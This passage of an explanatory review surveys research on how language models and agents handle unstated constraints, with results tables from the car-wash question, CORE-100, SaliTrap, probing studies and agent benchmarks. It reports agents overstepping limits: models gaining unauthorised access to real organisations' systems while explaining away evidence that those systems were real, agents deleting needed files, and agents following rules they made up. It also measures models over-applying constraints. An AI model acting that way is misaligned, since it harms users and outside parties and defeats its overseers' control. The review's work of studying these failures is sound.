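This process removed some conditions that are only sometimes true. One discarded scenario depended on jewellers not replacing watch batteries, but many do. Another depended on urgent-care clinics being unable to treat simple fractures, but many can. On questions like these, a model that ignores the supposed constraint may be correct even though the answer key marks it wrong.

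The study measures performance by selectivity. The constrained action is the one that makes sense because the constraint holds, such as driving 50 metres to a car wash. Selectivity is how often a model chooses that action when the constraint holds, minus how often it chooses it when the constraint doesn't:

```
selectivity = p(constrained action when the constraint holds)
            − p(constrained action when it does not)
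```

A model that always answers "drive" scores 1 − 1 = 0, although it would get 100% on a test that included only car wash trips requiring the car. Always answering "walk" also scores 0, and so does choosing by coin toss (0.5 − 0.5). A model that answers "drive" when the car is needed and "walk" when it isn't scores 1.

Ten models answered each version seven times in July 2026:

| | Chose the constrained action when the constraint held | Chose it when the constraint did not hold | Selectivity |
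|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 11.7% | 0.88 |
| *Human raters* | 96.5% | 9.8% | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4% | 12.1% | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3% | 16.7% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18.4% | 0.82 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 98.7% | 19.2% | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.0% | 22.6% | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.1% | 24.9% | 0.65 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.4% | 23.7% | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 30.6% | 0.61 |
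| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 39.4% | 0.41 |

The middle column of percentages shows the rate of over-applied constraints, which was 12% to 39% for the models and about 10% for people. The rate of missed constraints is 100% minus the first column. Claude Opus 4.6 missed none and would have ranked first on a test that counted only missed constraints, but it over-applied constraints in 18.4% of trials and ranked fourth among the models.

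DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as the human raters. That is a good result, especially since the human score is probably too high. Scenarios on which these same raters disagreed much were removed. The 20 raters were also trained, and may have read more carefully than the 10,000 people who answered the original question.

The paired test also corrected a conclusion about GPT-OSS-120B. In HOB, it was one of only two models that did better when the constraint was absent, which the first version described as a sign of genuine reasoning. In CORE-100, it missed constraints and over-applied them, and ranked eighth out of ten.

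### Missing a constraint and over-applying one are separate problems

Models missed presence constraints far more often than other kinds. On average, the ten models chose the constrained action in 73% of presence trials, compared with 92% to nearly 100% for the other four types. GPT-5.4 did so in only 47% of presence trials, although it made no errors on the other types when the constraint held. Llama 4 Scout did so in 28%. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose to drive only 46% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got every presence trial right, but there were only 16 such scenarios.

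Models over-applied constraints at more even rates, between 19% and 28% for every type. GPT-5.4 made both kinds of error, often choosing to walk to places where it needed the car, but also choosing the constrained action in about three out of ten trials where nothing required it.

CORE-100 also compares stated and unstated constraints, which maze research seems not to have done. A third version of each scenario adds a clause that states the prerequisite without saying what to do. This clause raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy from 80.4% to 96.7% and GPT-OSS-120B's from 87.4% to 98.4%, so both models could obey most of the constraints they had missed once these were stated. Models that rarely missed a constraint had little room to improve. A fourth version adds an uninformative clause of similar length, which made almost no difference, so the gains came from the information in the third version's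 clause rather than the longer prompt.

The grading can introduce errors. GPT-5.4 graded a sample of the answers twice, once with a description of the scenario's constraint and once without. Without the description, its grades in all 480 cases matched those of a simple program that read off each model's choice. With the description, GPT-5.4 enforced the constraint even in versions of the scenario that had removed it, and marked 95 of 96 correct answers there as wrong. An evaluator who used those grades would have concluded that the models over-applied constraints far more than they did.

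The forced choice may also exaggerate the errors, since an assistant in an ordinary conversation could ask where the car is. CORE-100 does not include the models of autumn 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which rarely ran into walls in mazes that had no written wall rule. If those models answer the original car-wash question correctly, they may just have learned the answer from the many discussions of it. The paired version partly guards against this, because a model that has memorised "drive" will be wrong when the car is already at the car wash.

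### When the request cannot work at all

At least one of the options in the car-wash question works. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, studied requests in which nothing the user proposes can work. Their benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 such requests, which involve things like carrying water in a slotted spoon, filling a battery-electric car at a petrol station, and paying with a photograph of banknotes. The prompts surround the impossible step with an average of six numbers, such as prices and distances, so that they read like ordinary calculation or scheduling problems. The correct response is to point out the impossible step rather than produce a plan that ignores it.

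| Model | Pointed out the problem and declined | Recognised the problem but carried on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 21.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 44.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 23.9% | 42.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8.8% | 23.8% |

The scores are low, but the researchers designed the prompts to produce failures. They had models rewrite each request to hide the problem better, and kept versions that a strong model got wrong. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the results therefore don't show how often models make such mistakes in everyday use. The comparison also puts Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 at a disadvantage against the other eight models tested, because the failures of those four determined which prompts qualified. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 still came first and second, so their lead over the eight models not used to select prompts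 is probably real.

SaliTrap also doesn't include matching requests that can be carried out, so it can't detect a model that finds a fatal flaw in every request. CORE-100 gives good reason to check for that. A matching version could ask about carrying water in an ordinary ladle, with the same prices and distances.

In all four of the benchmark's categories, models scored lower on prompts with more numbers, which fits the idea that irrelevant detail distracts models from the hidden condition. Wu and colleagues also report that models had the most trouble when a tool lacked a necessary property, like the spoon that cannot hold water. They suggest that this is because the prompt never mentions the missing property, much as the car-wash question never mentions where the car has to be. But GPT-5.5 did better on these traps than in any other category, avoiding 52.8% of them, while Claude Opus 4.7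 avoided 30.3%, its worst result in any category.

GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2 noticed the condition but still produced a plan that violated it more often than they declined. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li and colleagues argue that errors on the car-wash question have a similar cause, even when the model's answer doesn't mention the constraint.

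## Do models lack the knowledge, or fail to use it?

A model that recommends walking to the car wash may lack the knowledge that washing a car requires the car to be there, or it may have that knowledge and still answer based on the short distance. The fix depends on which is true, because reminding a model to apply a rule won't help if it doesn't have the rule.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a similar gap in how models reason about other people's beliefs, and divides the second explanation in two. A model might have the knowledge but not call on it without prompting. Or its internal activity might represent the right information without that information affecting its choice. For the car wash, these explanations predict different results:

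| Test | The model lacks the rule | It has the rule but doesn't call on it | It calls on the rule, but its choice ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about the rule directly | wrong answer | right answer | right answer |
| Draw attention to the car without adding information | no change | improvement | little change |
| State the rule in the prompt | improvement | improvement | perhaps no change |
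| Look for signs of the constraint in the model's internal activity | absent | absent | present |

Stating the rule should help both a model that lacks the knowledge and one that has it but fails to use it. So the gains on CORE-100 from a clause that stated the prerequisite don't show that the models already had that knowledge.

### Hints and follow-up questions

Hints that add no information are more useful for telling the explanations apart. In the first version of *The Model Says Walk*, Li and colleagues tested small changes of emphasis, such as "I want to get my car washed at the car wash". With hints, the share of HOB prompts that models answered correctly ten times out of ten rose from 59.2% to 74.5%. But some hints added information, for example that the person moving a 500-pound safe would be doing it alone.

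In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with no special instructions recommended walking to a car wash 100 metres away in all 20 trials. When Jo then asked how the car would get washed if the person walked, the model corrected itself 95% of the time. The question is leading, as Jo acknowledges, but it doesn't state that the car has to be at the car wash. In roughly a tenth of the failures across Jo's experiment, the model acknowledged this requirement and still recommended walking. One reply suggested driving the car through the wash bay on arrival.

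In SaliTrap, too, when GLM-5.1 recognised that a request could not work, it still carried on 62% of the time. Kimi K2 did so 64% of the time. Wu and colleagues give higher figures in their introduction, 86.2% and 81.8%, but these don't match their published outcome rates.

Wu and colleagues then asked about the relevant facts without the surrounding task, and models often answered correctly. They conclude that the task suppresses knowledge the models have. But they describe this as a test of cases where the model had already recognised the problem, so correct answers were to be expected. The test is much weaker evidence about cases where a model went ahead without noticing a problem, which made up 28.6% of GLM-5.1's answers and 60% of Doubao-Seed-2.0's.

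### Reading a constraint from internal activity

In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li and colleagues looked for the constraint inside two models, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B. A language model represents each token of its input as a long list of numbers, which it revises in a series of layers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these numbers:

```
score = w1·h1 + w2·h2 + … + wn·hn + b
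```

The `h` values are the model's numbers for one prompt at one layer. The researchers fit the weights `w` and the constant `b` to prompts with known labels. A score above zero means "the constraint applies". If the probe also labels new prompts correctly, the model's numbers must contain information that distinguishes prompts where the constraint applies from prompts where it doesn't.

The researchers took 100 scenarios from HOB, each with one version in which the constraint applied and one in which it didn't. They call this set CORE100, but it is different from the later CORE-100, which has closely matched pairs. For each layer, they trained a separate probe to tell the two versions apart from the activations at the last token of the prompt, then tested it on scenarios it had not seen. The best probe was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88% for GPT-OSS-20B, where guessing would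 score 50%.

The probes' scores correlated only weakly with the models' preference for the right answer (0.125 for Qwen3-14B and 0.224 for GPT-OSS-20B). The researchers therefore describe the failure as one of routing, in which the information exists but doesn't reach the decision.

To test this more directly, they used activation patching, which copies internal activations from one run of a model into another. They ran each model on a prompt that stated the constraint and saved the last token's activations at the layer where the probe worked best. Then they ran the model on a version that didn't state the constraint, replaced the corresponding activations with the saved ones, and measured how the answer changed.

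In Qwen3-14B, patching widened the gap in log-probability between the right answer and the wrong one by 6.4 nats (natural-log units), from 1.4 to 7.8. The right answer went from being about 4 times as likely as the wrong one to about 2,400 times. In GPT-OSS-20B, the same procedure shifted the gap by only 0.07 nats, toward the wrong answer.

### Why a good probe is weak evidence

A probe can succeed without detecting the constraint. HOB's constraint-absent versions changed much more than the constraint, for example by replacing the car that needed washing with a gift card, so the probe might have learned to recognise the wording writers used when they removed a constraint. Testing the probe on new scenarios rules out the possibility that it succeeded by memorising individual prompts, but not that it relied on wording many prompts share.

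GPT-OSS-20B's probe may have picked up only surface wording. It was already 82% accurate at layer 2 of a model whose layers run from 0 to 24, which is early for the model to have inferred what a task requires. Qwen3-14B's probe accuracy rose more gradually, from 77% at layer 2 to 94.5% at layer 27, so its probe may have picked up more than surface wording. Even then, a model could represent the difference between washing a car and buying a gift card without representing that only washing the car requires the car.

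Using the later minimal pairs would reduce this problem but not remove it, because even a two-word edit changes the wording. A stricter test would train a probe on one kind of constraint, such as objects that must be present, and test it on another, such as shops that are closed. If the probe still worked, the result would be hard to explain by wording alone.

The patching result also has more than one explanation. The procedure replaced all the numbers at the last token, so it may have transferred a preference for driving as well as, or instead of, information about the constraint. The researchers planned a control that shuffled the saved numbers between scenarios, but they report no result for it. They report that patching the constraint-absent prompts reduced Qwen3-14B's preference for the right answer by only 0.84 nats, and they take this as a sign that the repair was selective. The small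 reduction is puzzling, because adding the information that a constraint applies should have pushed those prompts towards the wrong answer too.

The average shift also doesn't show how many errors patching fixed, since Qwen3-14B already favored the right answer on average. Patching may have failed with GPT-OSS-20B only because the researchers patched the wrong place. They changed one layer at one token, and acknowledge that changing several layers might work.

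*Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a medical study, found a similar gap between a model's internal activity and its output. Given a random hazardous case and a random harmless one, a probe on Qwen 2.5 7B scored the hazardous case higher 98.2% of the time, but the model's written answers detected only 45.1% of the hazards. The paper reports this as a gap of 53 percentage points, but the two figures measure different things. A model could rank cases almost perfectly and still flag fewer than half of the hazards if it needed too much evidence before giving a warning.

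### A model that walks into walls it has reported

The closest evidence about walls comes from Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B navigate a 9-by-9 text grid to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In three wall collisions they examined, the model correctly identified the direction as blocked in response to a separate question, but still selected that move. This is what a failure to use knowledge would look like, but three selected examples don't show how common it is.

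The researchers also measured how well the model's actions fitted its apparent beliefs over 3,194 decisions. They used probes to estimate where the model took the agent to be, and the model's own choices to estimate how much it valued each position. The belief-action gap is the expected value it lost by not taking the best action given those beliefs:

```
gap = expected value of the best action − expected value of the chosen action
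```

Suppose a model is 90% sure that a wall is on its right and 10% sure that the way is open. If moving right is worth 0 when blocked and 10 when open, its expected value is 1. If moving down is worth 5 either way, moving right leaves a gap of 4 between the expected value of the model's choice and that of the better move.

The model's actions fitted its estimated beliefs better after it reasoned, with the average gap falling from 0.467 to 0.268. But the agent's position became harder to read from the model's internal activity, as the probe's accuracy in identifying the agent's exact cell fell from 34.8% to 13.1%. The size of the gap is uncertain because the estimated values correctly predicted the model's choice among four moves only 29.2% of the time before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards.

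Okcu and colleagues could control the model's moves only to a limited extent by changing its internal activity. Patching had also failed with the same model on everyday requests. Replacing the model's written reasoning with reasoning from another decision was far more effective. This suggests that prompts that change what a model writes before it answers may be a more practical remedy.

### Asking the model to state what the task requires

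Jo tested such a prompt on the car-wash question. The prompt used STAR, a method for answering interview questions that covers the situation, task, action and result in order, so the model had to write down the task before it recommended anything.

| Instructions given to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Recommended driving |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 |
| Act as an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| Adviser, plus facts about the user, including that the car is in the driveway | 6 of 20 |
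| Adviser, plus STAR | 17 of 20 |
| Adviser, plus STAR and the facts | 19 of 20 |

STAR raised the success rate from 0% to 85%. The first version of *The Model Says Walk* reported the starting point as 30%, but that was the result for the prompt that gave the car's location. STAR added no facts about cars, so the improvement is good evidence that the model already had the knowledge it needed. The model described the task as being about the car, such as getting it to the car wash, in all 17 successes, and as being about the person in the three failures.

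It is less clear whether STAR improved the model's judgment. Jo did not test a version in which the car was already at the car wash, so a prompt that simply made the model favour driving would have scored just as well.

The improvement also depended on the rest of the prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended driving in 100 of 100 trials with the short STAR prompt. When STAR was part of a prompt of more than 60 lines for an interview-coaching product, the model succeeded in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. Sonnet 4.6 was not tested without STAR, so it is unclear how much of the perfect score was due to the method.

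Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before it reasons. In one separate manual test, the reply first recommended walking, then noted that the car had to be driven there, and finally recommended driving. That reply fits Jo's explanation well, but none of the 20 replies in the condition that scored zero mentioned the constraint. In most of these failures, the long prompt seems to have kept the model from considering what the task required at all.

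### Do the gains survive a paired test?

Li and colleagues tried a more general instruction on HOB, asking models to list the conditions necessary for the goal before answering. Accuracy rose by 9 points for Llama 4 Scout and 6.3 points for GPT-5.4, but fell slightly for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They took these results as a sign that models could supply their own hints.

The revised study separated the prompts by whether the constraint applied, and counted a prompt as correct only if the model answered it correctly in all ten attempts. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy fell from 66.9% to 57% on prompts where the constraint applied and rose from 28.4% to 58.2% on those where it didn't. Its overall gain therefore came from over-applying constraints less often, even though it missed more of the constraints that did apply. GPT-5.4 improved on both kinds of prompt, by 10.6 and 12.1 points.

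Li and colleagues then tested four instructions on CORE-100. These figures show how much each one changed selectivity, which falls when a model misses constraints or over-applies them:

| Model | Think step by step | List preconditions | Break down the goal | Imagine something important is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.013 | +0.027 | +0.010 | +0.026 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +0.004 | −0.010 | +0.041 | −0.311 |
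| GPT-5.4 | +0.001 | −0.044 | −0.014 | +0.009 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.009 | −0.019 | −0.056 | −0.070 |

Most of the changes are too small to distinguish from chance. Of the 12 planned comparisons, which left out the last instruction, only DeepSeek R1's gain from breaking down the goal remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. Asking DeepSeek R1 to imagine that something important was missing made it choose the constrained action 31 percentage points more often when nothing required it.

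These results are a fairer test of the instructions than the early gains, but they don't show that prompting never works. Claude Opus 4.6 already caught every constraint, so it could improve only by over-applying fewer of them. Llama 4 Scout, which had the most room to improve, was not part of this test. Wu and colleagues report that simple prompts greatly reduced errors on SaliTrap, but prompts that made models treat every request as suspect would have the same effect.

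### Does prompting make models over-apply constraints?

The probe study makes a much stronger claim, that prompting does serious harm. Across ten models, each of the four instructions raised average accuracy by only 1 to 4 points when the constraint applied, and lowered it by 42 to 48 points when it didn't. The results of the paired test on CORE-100 are very different, even for the same instruction and the same models. Here is the fall in accuracy on constraint-absent prompts after models were asked to think step by step:

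| Model | Probe study | CORE-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.4 points | 1.3 points |
| DeepSeek R1 | 56.9 points | 1.3 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.8 points | 0.3 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 63.7 points | −0.5 points (a slight gain) |

The two studies differ in their grading as well as their scenarios. For CORE-100, a simple program extracted each model's choice. In the probe study, another language model, Qwen3-32B, graded the answers using a prompt from the earlier HOB research. The grading difference matters because when GPT-5.4 graded CORE-100 answers using a description of the original constraint, it rejected nearly all the correct answers where the constraint was absent. In the probe study, too, accuracy collapses only where the constraint is absent.

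Its test of longer reasoning points more strongly to an error. The researchers set limits of 256 to 16,384 tokens on four models' reasoning, but the limits had no effect on DeepSeek R1, which has no such setting. Even so, DeepSeek R1's reported accuracy on constraint-absent prompts fell from 76.4% in the original test to 17% to 20% in this one, while its accuracy on the other prompts barely changed. The study also reports an accuracy of −2% for Claude Opus 4.6, which is impossible.

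Faulty grading is the most likely explanation, but the published details don't prove it. In HOB itself, the grader was told there was no constraint when the constraint had been removed. The probe study doesn't specify whether the grader got that information in the prompting and reasoning tests. If the grader got the original constraint instead, it would probably have rejected correct answers. Regrading the raw answers without any description of the constraint would show how much of the harm is real.

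Until then, the harm figures deserve little weight, and the CORE-100 results are a better guide to what these instructions do. No paired test has yet measured the effect of longer reasoning. In the grid experiment, GPT-OSS-20B typically chose its move about halfway through its reasoning, so some of the extra text a model writes may come too late to change its choice. The grading problem doesn't affect the probe and patching results, because they rely on the models' internal activity and answer probabilities.

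## What do agents do when their instructions are incomplete?

The car-wash question called for an immediate answer. An agent, a model that acts through tools and sees the results, can also inspect its environment, try an action, or ask the person who gave the instructions.

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 real sessions between users and coding agents. In 56% of them, the opening instructions left out requirements that turned out to be necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, the agent could have inferred 52% from the project itself, but not the rest.

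### Agents that do not look

Implicit Intelligence, the benchmark by Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, gives an agent control of a simulated iPhone. The agent receives a request and a list of the apps and settings it can use, but isn't told the hidden requirements. It can take up to 50 steps and inspect anything on the phone, but it can't ask the user questions.

In one scenario, a user wants to delete old interview recordings to free up storage. The phone holds six recordings, and four are older than the 90-day retention period. Two of those four are attached to unfinished reminders, so the user still needs them. Gemini 3 Flash checked the reminders and deleted only the other two. GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 went by date alone and deleted all four.

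Each of the 205 scenarios has several criteria, and an agent passes only if it meets them all. So an agent with an independent 90% chance of meeting each of four criteria would pass only 66% of the time. GPT-5.2 Pro did best of the 16 models in the original test, passing 48.3% of scenarios and meeting an average of 72.7% of the criteria. Claude Opus 4.6 leads a later ranking by Sirdeshmukh and Wetter with 53.2%. The newer Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 Pro score 45.9% and 43.9%, but the margins of error are about seven points, so the order is uncertain.

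These scores don't measure how often agents would fail on ordinary requests, because the researchers had a model make the scenarios harder and kept only those that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. They also did not pair each scenario with a version that lacked the hidden requirement, so the benchmark provides little evidence about how often agents apply constraints where they aren't needed.

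The agents' main error was acting without checking their surroundings. In one case, a user asks for captions during a lecture while the phone is sending its audio to an Apple TV. Most agents turned on the phone's captions, although a single check would have shown that they needed to change the setting on the television. Eight models made this kind of mistake, which occurred in 73% of the scenarios that involved sending media to another device. Unlike the models that misread pictures of mazes, these agents could easily have read the information, but they didn't request it.

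Other agents found the right feature but set up only part of it. When two people wanted to share a pair of earbuds, 89% of agents combined the left and right channels so that each person would hear everything. Only 11% also evened out the volume between the two earbuds.

### Objects that are not ready to use

In DynAfford, the household benchmark in *ADAPT*, objects are sometimes unusable. For example, an agent may be told to put a cloth in a drawer, but the cloth is dirty. The instruction is the same whether the cloth is dirty or clean, but the agent succeeds only if a clean cloth ends up in the drawer. The benchmark measures how many tasks an agent completes and, for partial credit, how many of the goal's conditions it meets.

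The researchers also built a module, itself called ADAPT, that checks an object before the agent uses it. A small vision-language model compares the current view with one picture of the object in a usable state and one in an unusable state. If the object looks unusable, a language model chooses a remedy, such as washing the cloth or waiting for a microwave to become free. The agent then returns to its original plan.

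The table shows results for CAPEAM, a household agent from 2023, on tasks with unusable objects in rooms it had not trained on:

| Version | Tasks completed | Goal conditions met |
|---|---|---|
| CAPEAM alone | 6.15% | 33.49% |
| CAPEAM with ADAPT | 27.69% | 44.01% |
| CAPEAM with a rule-based program that knows each object's true state | 46.15% | 52.99% |

In one task, CAPEAM had to microwave an egg but kept trying to use an occupied microwave and failed after 797 steps. With ADAPT, it waited until the microwave was free and finished in 206 steps.

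The researchers conclude that the main difficulty is recognising an object's state from images. The gap between the last two rows supports this, but more than half the tasks still failed when the program knew the true states, so there must be other serious problems.

ADAPT also infers less than its results might suggest. It checks only types of object already known to become unusable, and the researchers trained its vision model on pictures labelled "available" or "unavailable". The module was therefore given much of the rule and mainly had to recognise when it applied. The researchers switched ADAPT on only for tasks with an unusable object, so the main results don't measure how often it would wash a clean cloth. CAPEAM is too old for its scores to indicate what the agents of late 2026 can do.

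### Constraints that appear after a plan breaks them

In *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026), the agent learns about constraints by proposing plans that violate them. The benchmark has 307 household tasks, such as removing wrinkles from a suit. If the agent suggests ironing it, a simulated user might reply that there is no iron at home. The user might also be worried about tools that produce high heat, which would rule out several other methods. The agent then revises its plan. It fails if it runs out of turns, or if it goes two turns in a row without either finding a valid plan or breaking a new constraint.

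To succeed, the final plan must satisfy every constraint. Language-model judges must also give it at least 4 out of 5 on each of four measures: whether the tools are available, whether they could physically do the job, whether the plan would achieve the goal, and whether it is safe. At the middle difficulty level, each task has about 20 constraints from the environment and 22 from the user.

| Model | Ended with a plan that broke no constraint | Also met the quality standard |
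|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.6% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 85.3% | 61.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.2% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.2% | 34.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.7% | 29.3% |

Most failures at this level came from plans that followed the rules but wouldn't work well. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best at finding a plan that broke no constraint, but it succeeded on only about a third of its tasks. The judges scored the models lowest on whether the plan would achieve the goal, and second lowest on whether the tools could physically do what the plan required.

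Forgetting constraints was a smaller problem. When Liu and colleagues reminded the models at every turn of all the constraints revealed so far, the models broke fewer of them, but accuracy rose by less than 3% for three of the four models tested. Telling models which quality measures they had failed raised accuracy by about 10%, but the revised plans often broke constraints that earlier plans had met.

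AdaPlanBench measures adaptation better than inference. It created many of its constraints by having models propose plans and then banning the tools those plans used. An agent can't infer from common sense that a particular home has no iron, because that is an unstated fact rather than an unstated rule.

### Limits that produce no bump

Some unstated constraints, such as a missing iron, physically stop the agent, as a wall would. Others, such as a user's dislike of high heat, are more like a "do not enter" sign, which the agent can ignore. DynAfford includes both kinds. The agent can't use an occupied microwave, but nothing physically stops it from putting a dirty cloth in a drawer.

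Agents usually get no error message when they violate a privacy limit or a limit on irreversible actions. In Implicit Intelligence, the simulated phone deletes a file the same way whether or not there is a backup. In another scenario, a student wants to email a lab report, and two of the three possible files contain participants' names and dates of birth. Claude Opus 4.6 read all three and sent the clean one. GPT-5 attached files without reading them, and the email went out normally, so an agent that learned only from error messages would conclude that it had done well.

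In AdaPlanBench, models found constraints from the user harder than constraints from the environment. This doesn't show that limits on what is permitted are harder in general, because a user constraint may exclude more options. For example, a dislike of heat may rule out an iron, a steamer and a hair dryer, while a missing iron rules out only the iron. The simulated user also objects to every violation, so models get feedback when they violate a preference, much as they would from hitting a wall.

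The best evidence on missing feedback comes from TiGanEval, a benchmark Liu and colleagues built to study incomplete instructions. In one example, checkout keeps timing out, and a user asks the agent to add a module that retries the payment. Most of the timed-out payments went through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. The user doesn't know this, but the agent can find it in the records. Every task has five requirements, which the agent can discover by reading the project's files or running its code, and the agent succeeds only if it meets all five.

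The eight strongest models succeeded 53 to 67 percentage points less often on their first submission when the instructions were incomplete. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate, for instance, fell from 64.1% to 10.9%. The models could submit up to four times, and the simulated user reported a visible problem after each failure, but no model fully closed the gap.

Models had more trouble with unstated requirements in research tasks than in software tasks. With incomplete instructions, the strongest models achieved 56% to 81% of their full-instruction score on software tasks, but only 30% to 66% on research tasks. One possible reason is that code that breaks a requirement often fails visibly when the agent runs it, while an experiment that lacks a control usually still runs. The research tasks were also harder even with full instructions and differed in other ways, so the lack of visible failures may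 explain only part of the difference.

Agents don't always respond to visible failures. Liu and colleagues audited 100 failed attempts and found that in 21%, the agent had run a test that displayed the violation but never fixed the problem. In another 25%, the agent followed a rule it had made up instead of the one in the project's documentation.

### When is it worth testing a rule?

The 3-by-3 grid from earlier shows how an agent might choose between assuming, testing and asking. The route around the wall takes four moves, and going straight through would take two. If the agent tries the wall and can pass, it saves two moves. If the wall stops it, it has wasted one move and must still take the detour. Let `p` be the agent's estimate of the chance that the wall is passable:

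```
expected saving from trying = 2p − 1 × (1 − p) = 3p − 1
```

Trying to enter a cell saves moves on average only if `p`, the chance that the cell is passable, is greater than one in three. Few people would put the chance that high for an ordinary wall, so it is sensible to assume that a wall blocks movement. For a cell marked "zone-7", a 50% estimate might be reasonable, and trying would then save half a move on average.

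The answer also depends on how often the agent will use what it learns. Suppose it will play ten boards with the same layout and rule. A failed test still wastes one move, but a successful one now saves 20, so the test is worth trying if its chance of success is above 1 in 21, or about 5%.

A failed test can cost much more than one move. If the cell might contain a hole that damages the agent, let `L` be the cost of a failed test, measured in moves:

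```
try if 2p > L × (1 − p), which means p > L / (L + 2)
```

The threshold is 33% when `L` is 1, 83% when `L` is 10, and 98% when `L` is 100. If the damage is irreversible and no saving could make up for it, the agent should not try while there is any real chance of failure.

Asking gives the agent the answer without that risk. If a question costs as much as `c` moves and the person knows the answer, the expected saving is `2p − c`. For a 50% chance that the cell is passable and a question that costs 0.75 moves, the three choices compare as follows:

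| Choice | Expected saving if a failed test costs 1 move | Expected saving if a failed test costs 100 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the cell is blocked | 0 | 0 |
| Test it | 0.5 | −49 |
| Ask | 0.25 | 0.25 |

An agent should test when failure would do little harm and ask when the harm would be serious. But if asking took more than one move, the agent facing serious harm should take the detour, because having a safe alternative limits how much a question can be worth. If the only route to the goal went through the uncertain cell, the alternative to asking would be to give up, so the answer would be much more valuable.

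This calculation assumes that a test reveals whether the rule exists. Crossing a "do not enter" cell doesn't reveal this, so the agent has to make an assumption or ask. AdaPlanBench suggests a useful middle course of showing someone the plan before carrying it out, so that they can object to a step such as deleting files.

The choice also depends on an honest estimate of the odds. In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions had wrongly told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic had first explained the incidents as mainly operational failures, in which the models seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. After further analysis, it concluded that the models had tended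 to discount evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. In the most serious case, clearer evidence made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed its actions until the evidence was unambiguous. Even a modest chance that the surroundings are real is a reason to stop when a mistake could harm other people, but an agent that explains away the evidence will underestimate that chance and carry on.

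### Do agents ask too little or too much?

KnowNo, a robot-planning system from 2023, used a statistical threshold to decide when to ask for help. A language model proposed several next actions and gave each a probability, and the system discarded those below the threshold. The researchers set the threshold using examples with known answers, so that the remaining options would include a correct one at a chosen rate, such as 85% of the time. The robot acted if only one option remained and asked for help if several did. For example, a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave might see two bowls and ask which one. The chosen rate was guaranteed only if new situations resembled the examples.

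Later research found that language models often failed to ask for missing information. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) reported that models had trouble telling complete programming instructions from incomplete ones, although interacting with the user improved their performance by up to 74%. According to *AgentAbstain* (2026), one earlier benchmark found that ten models asked too little, and that the problem worsened as conversations went on. Another found that agents tended to make up missing inputs for software tools instead of asking for them.

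*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 programming and database tasks that an agent can't solve without asking questions. Each task is missing three to five pieces of information, such as the definition of "quick" in a request to count "quick pit stops". The agent can't find or guess this information, but a simulated person will supply it if the agent asks a relevant question. In TiGanEval, by contrast, the answers are in the project and the user may not know them.

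To discourage agents from asking about everything, the researchers used a score called Ask-F1. It is the harmonic mean of recall, the share of gaps that the agent asks about, and precision, the share of its questions that concern a real gap. Like the exploration-walk score for domain files, it is low if either rate is low.

Suppose an agent's instructions have five gaps. The agent asks 50 questions and finds four of the gaps, but only four of its questions are relevant. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

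These were the results for the database tasks in April 2026, counting a task as solved if the model succeeded in any of three attempts:

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |

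The two GPT models missed most of the gaps in their instructions. Gemini found more of them but also asked more irrelevant questions. All four models did worse on the programming tasks, where the best success rate was 9.4%.

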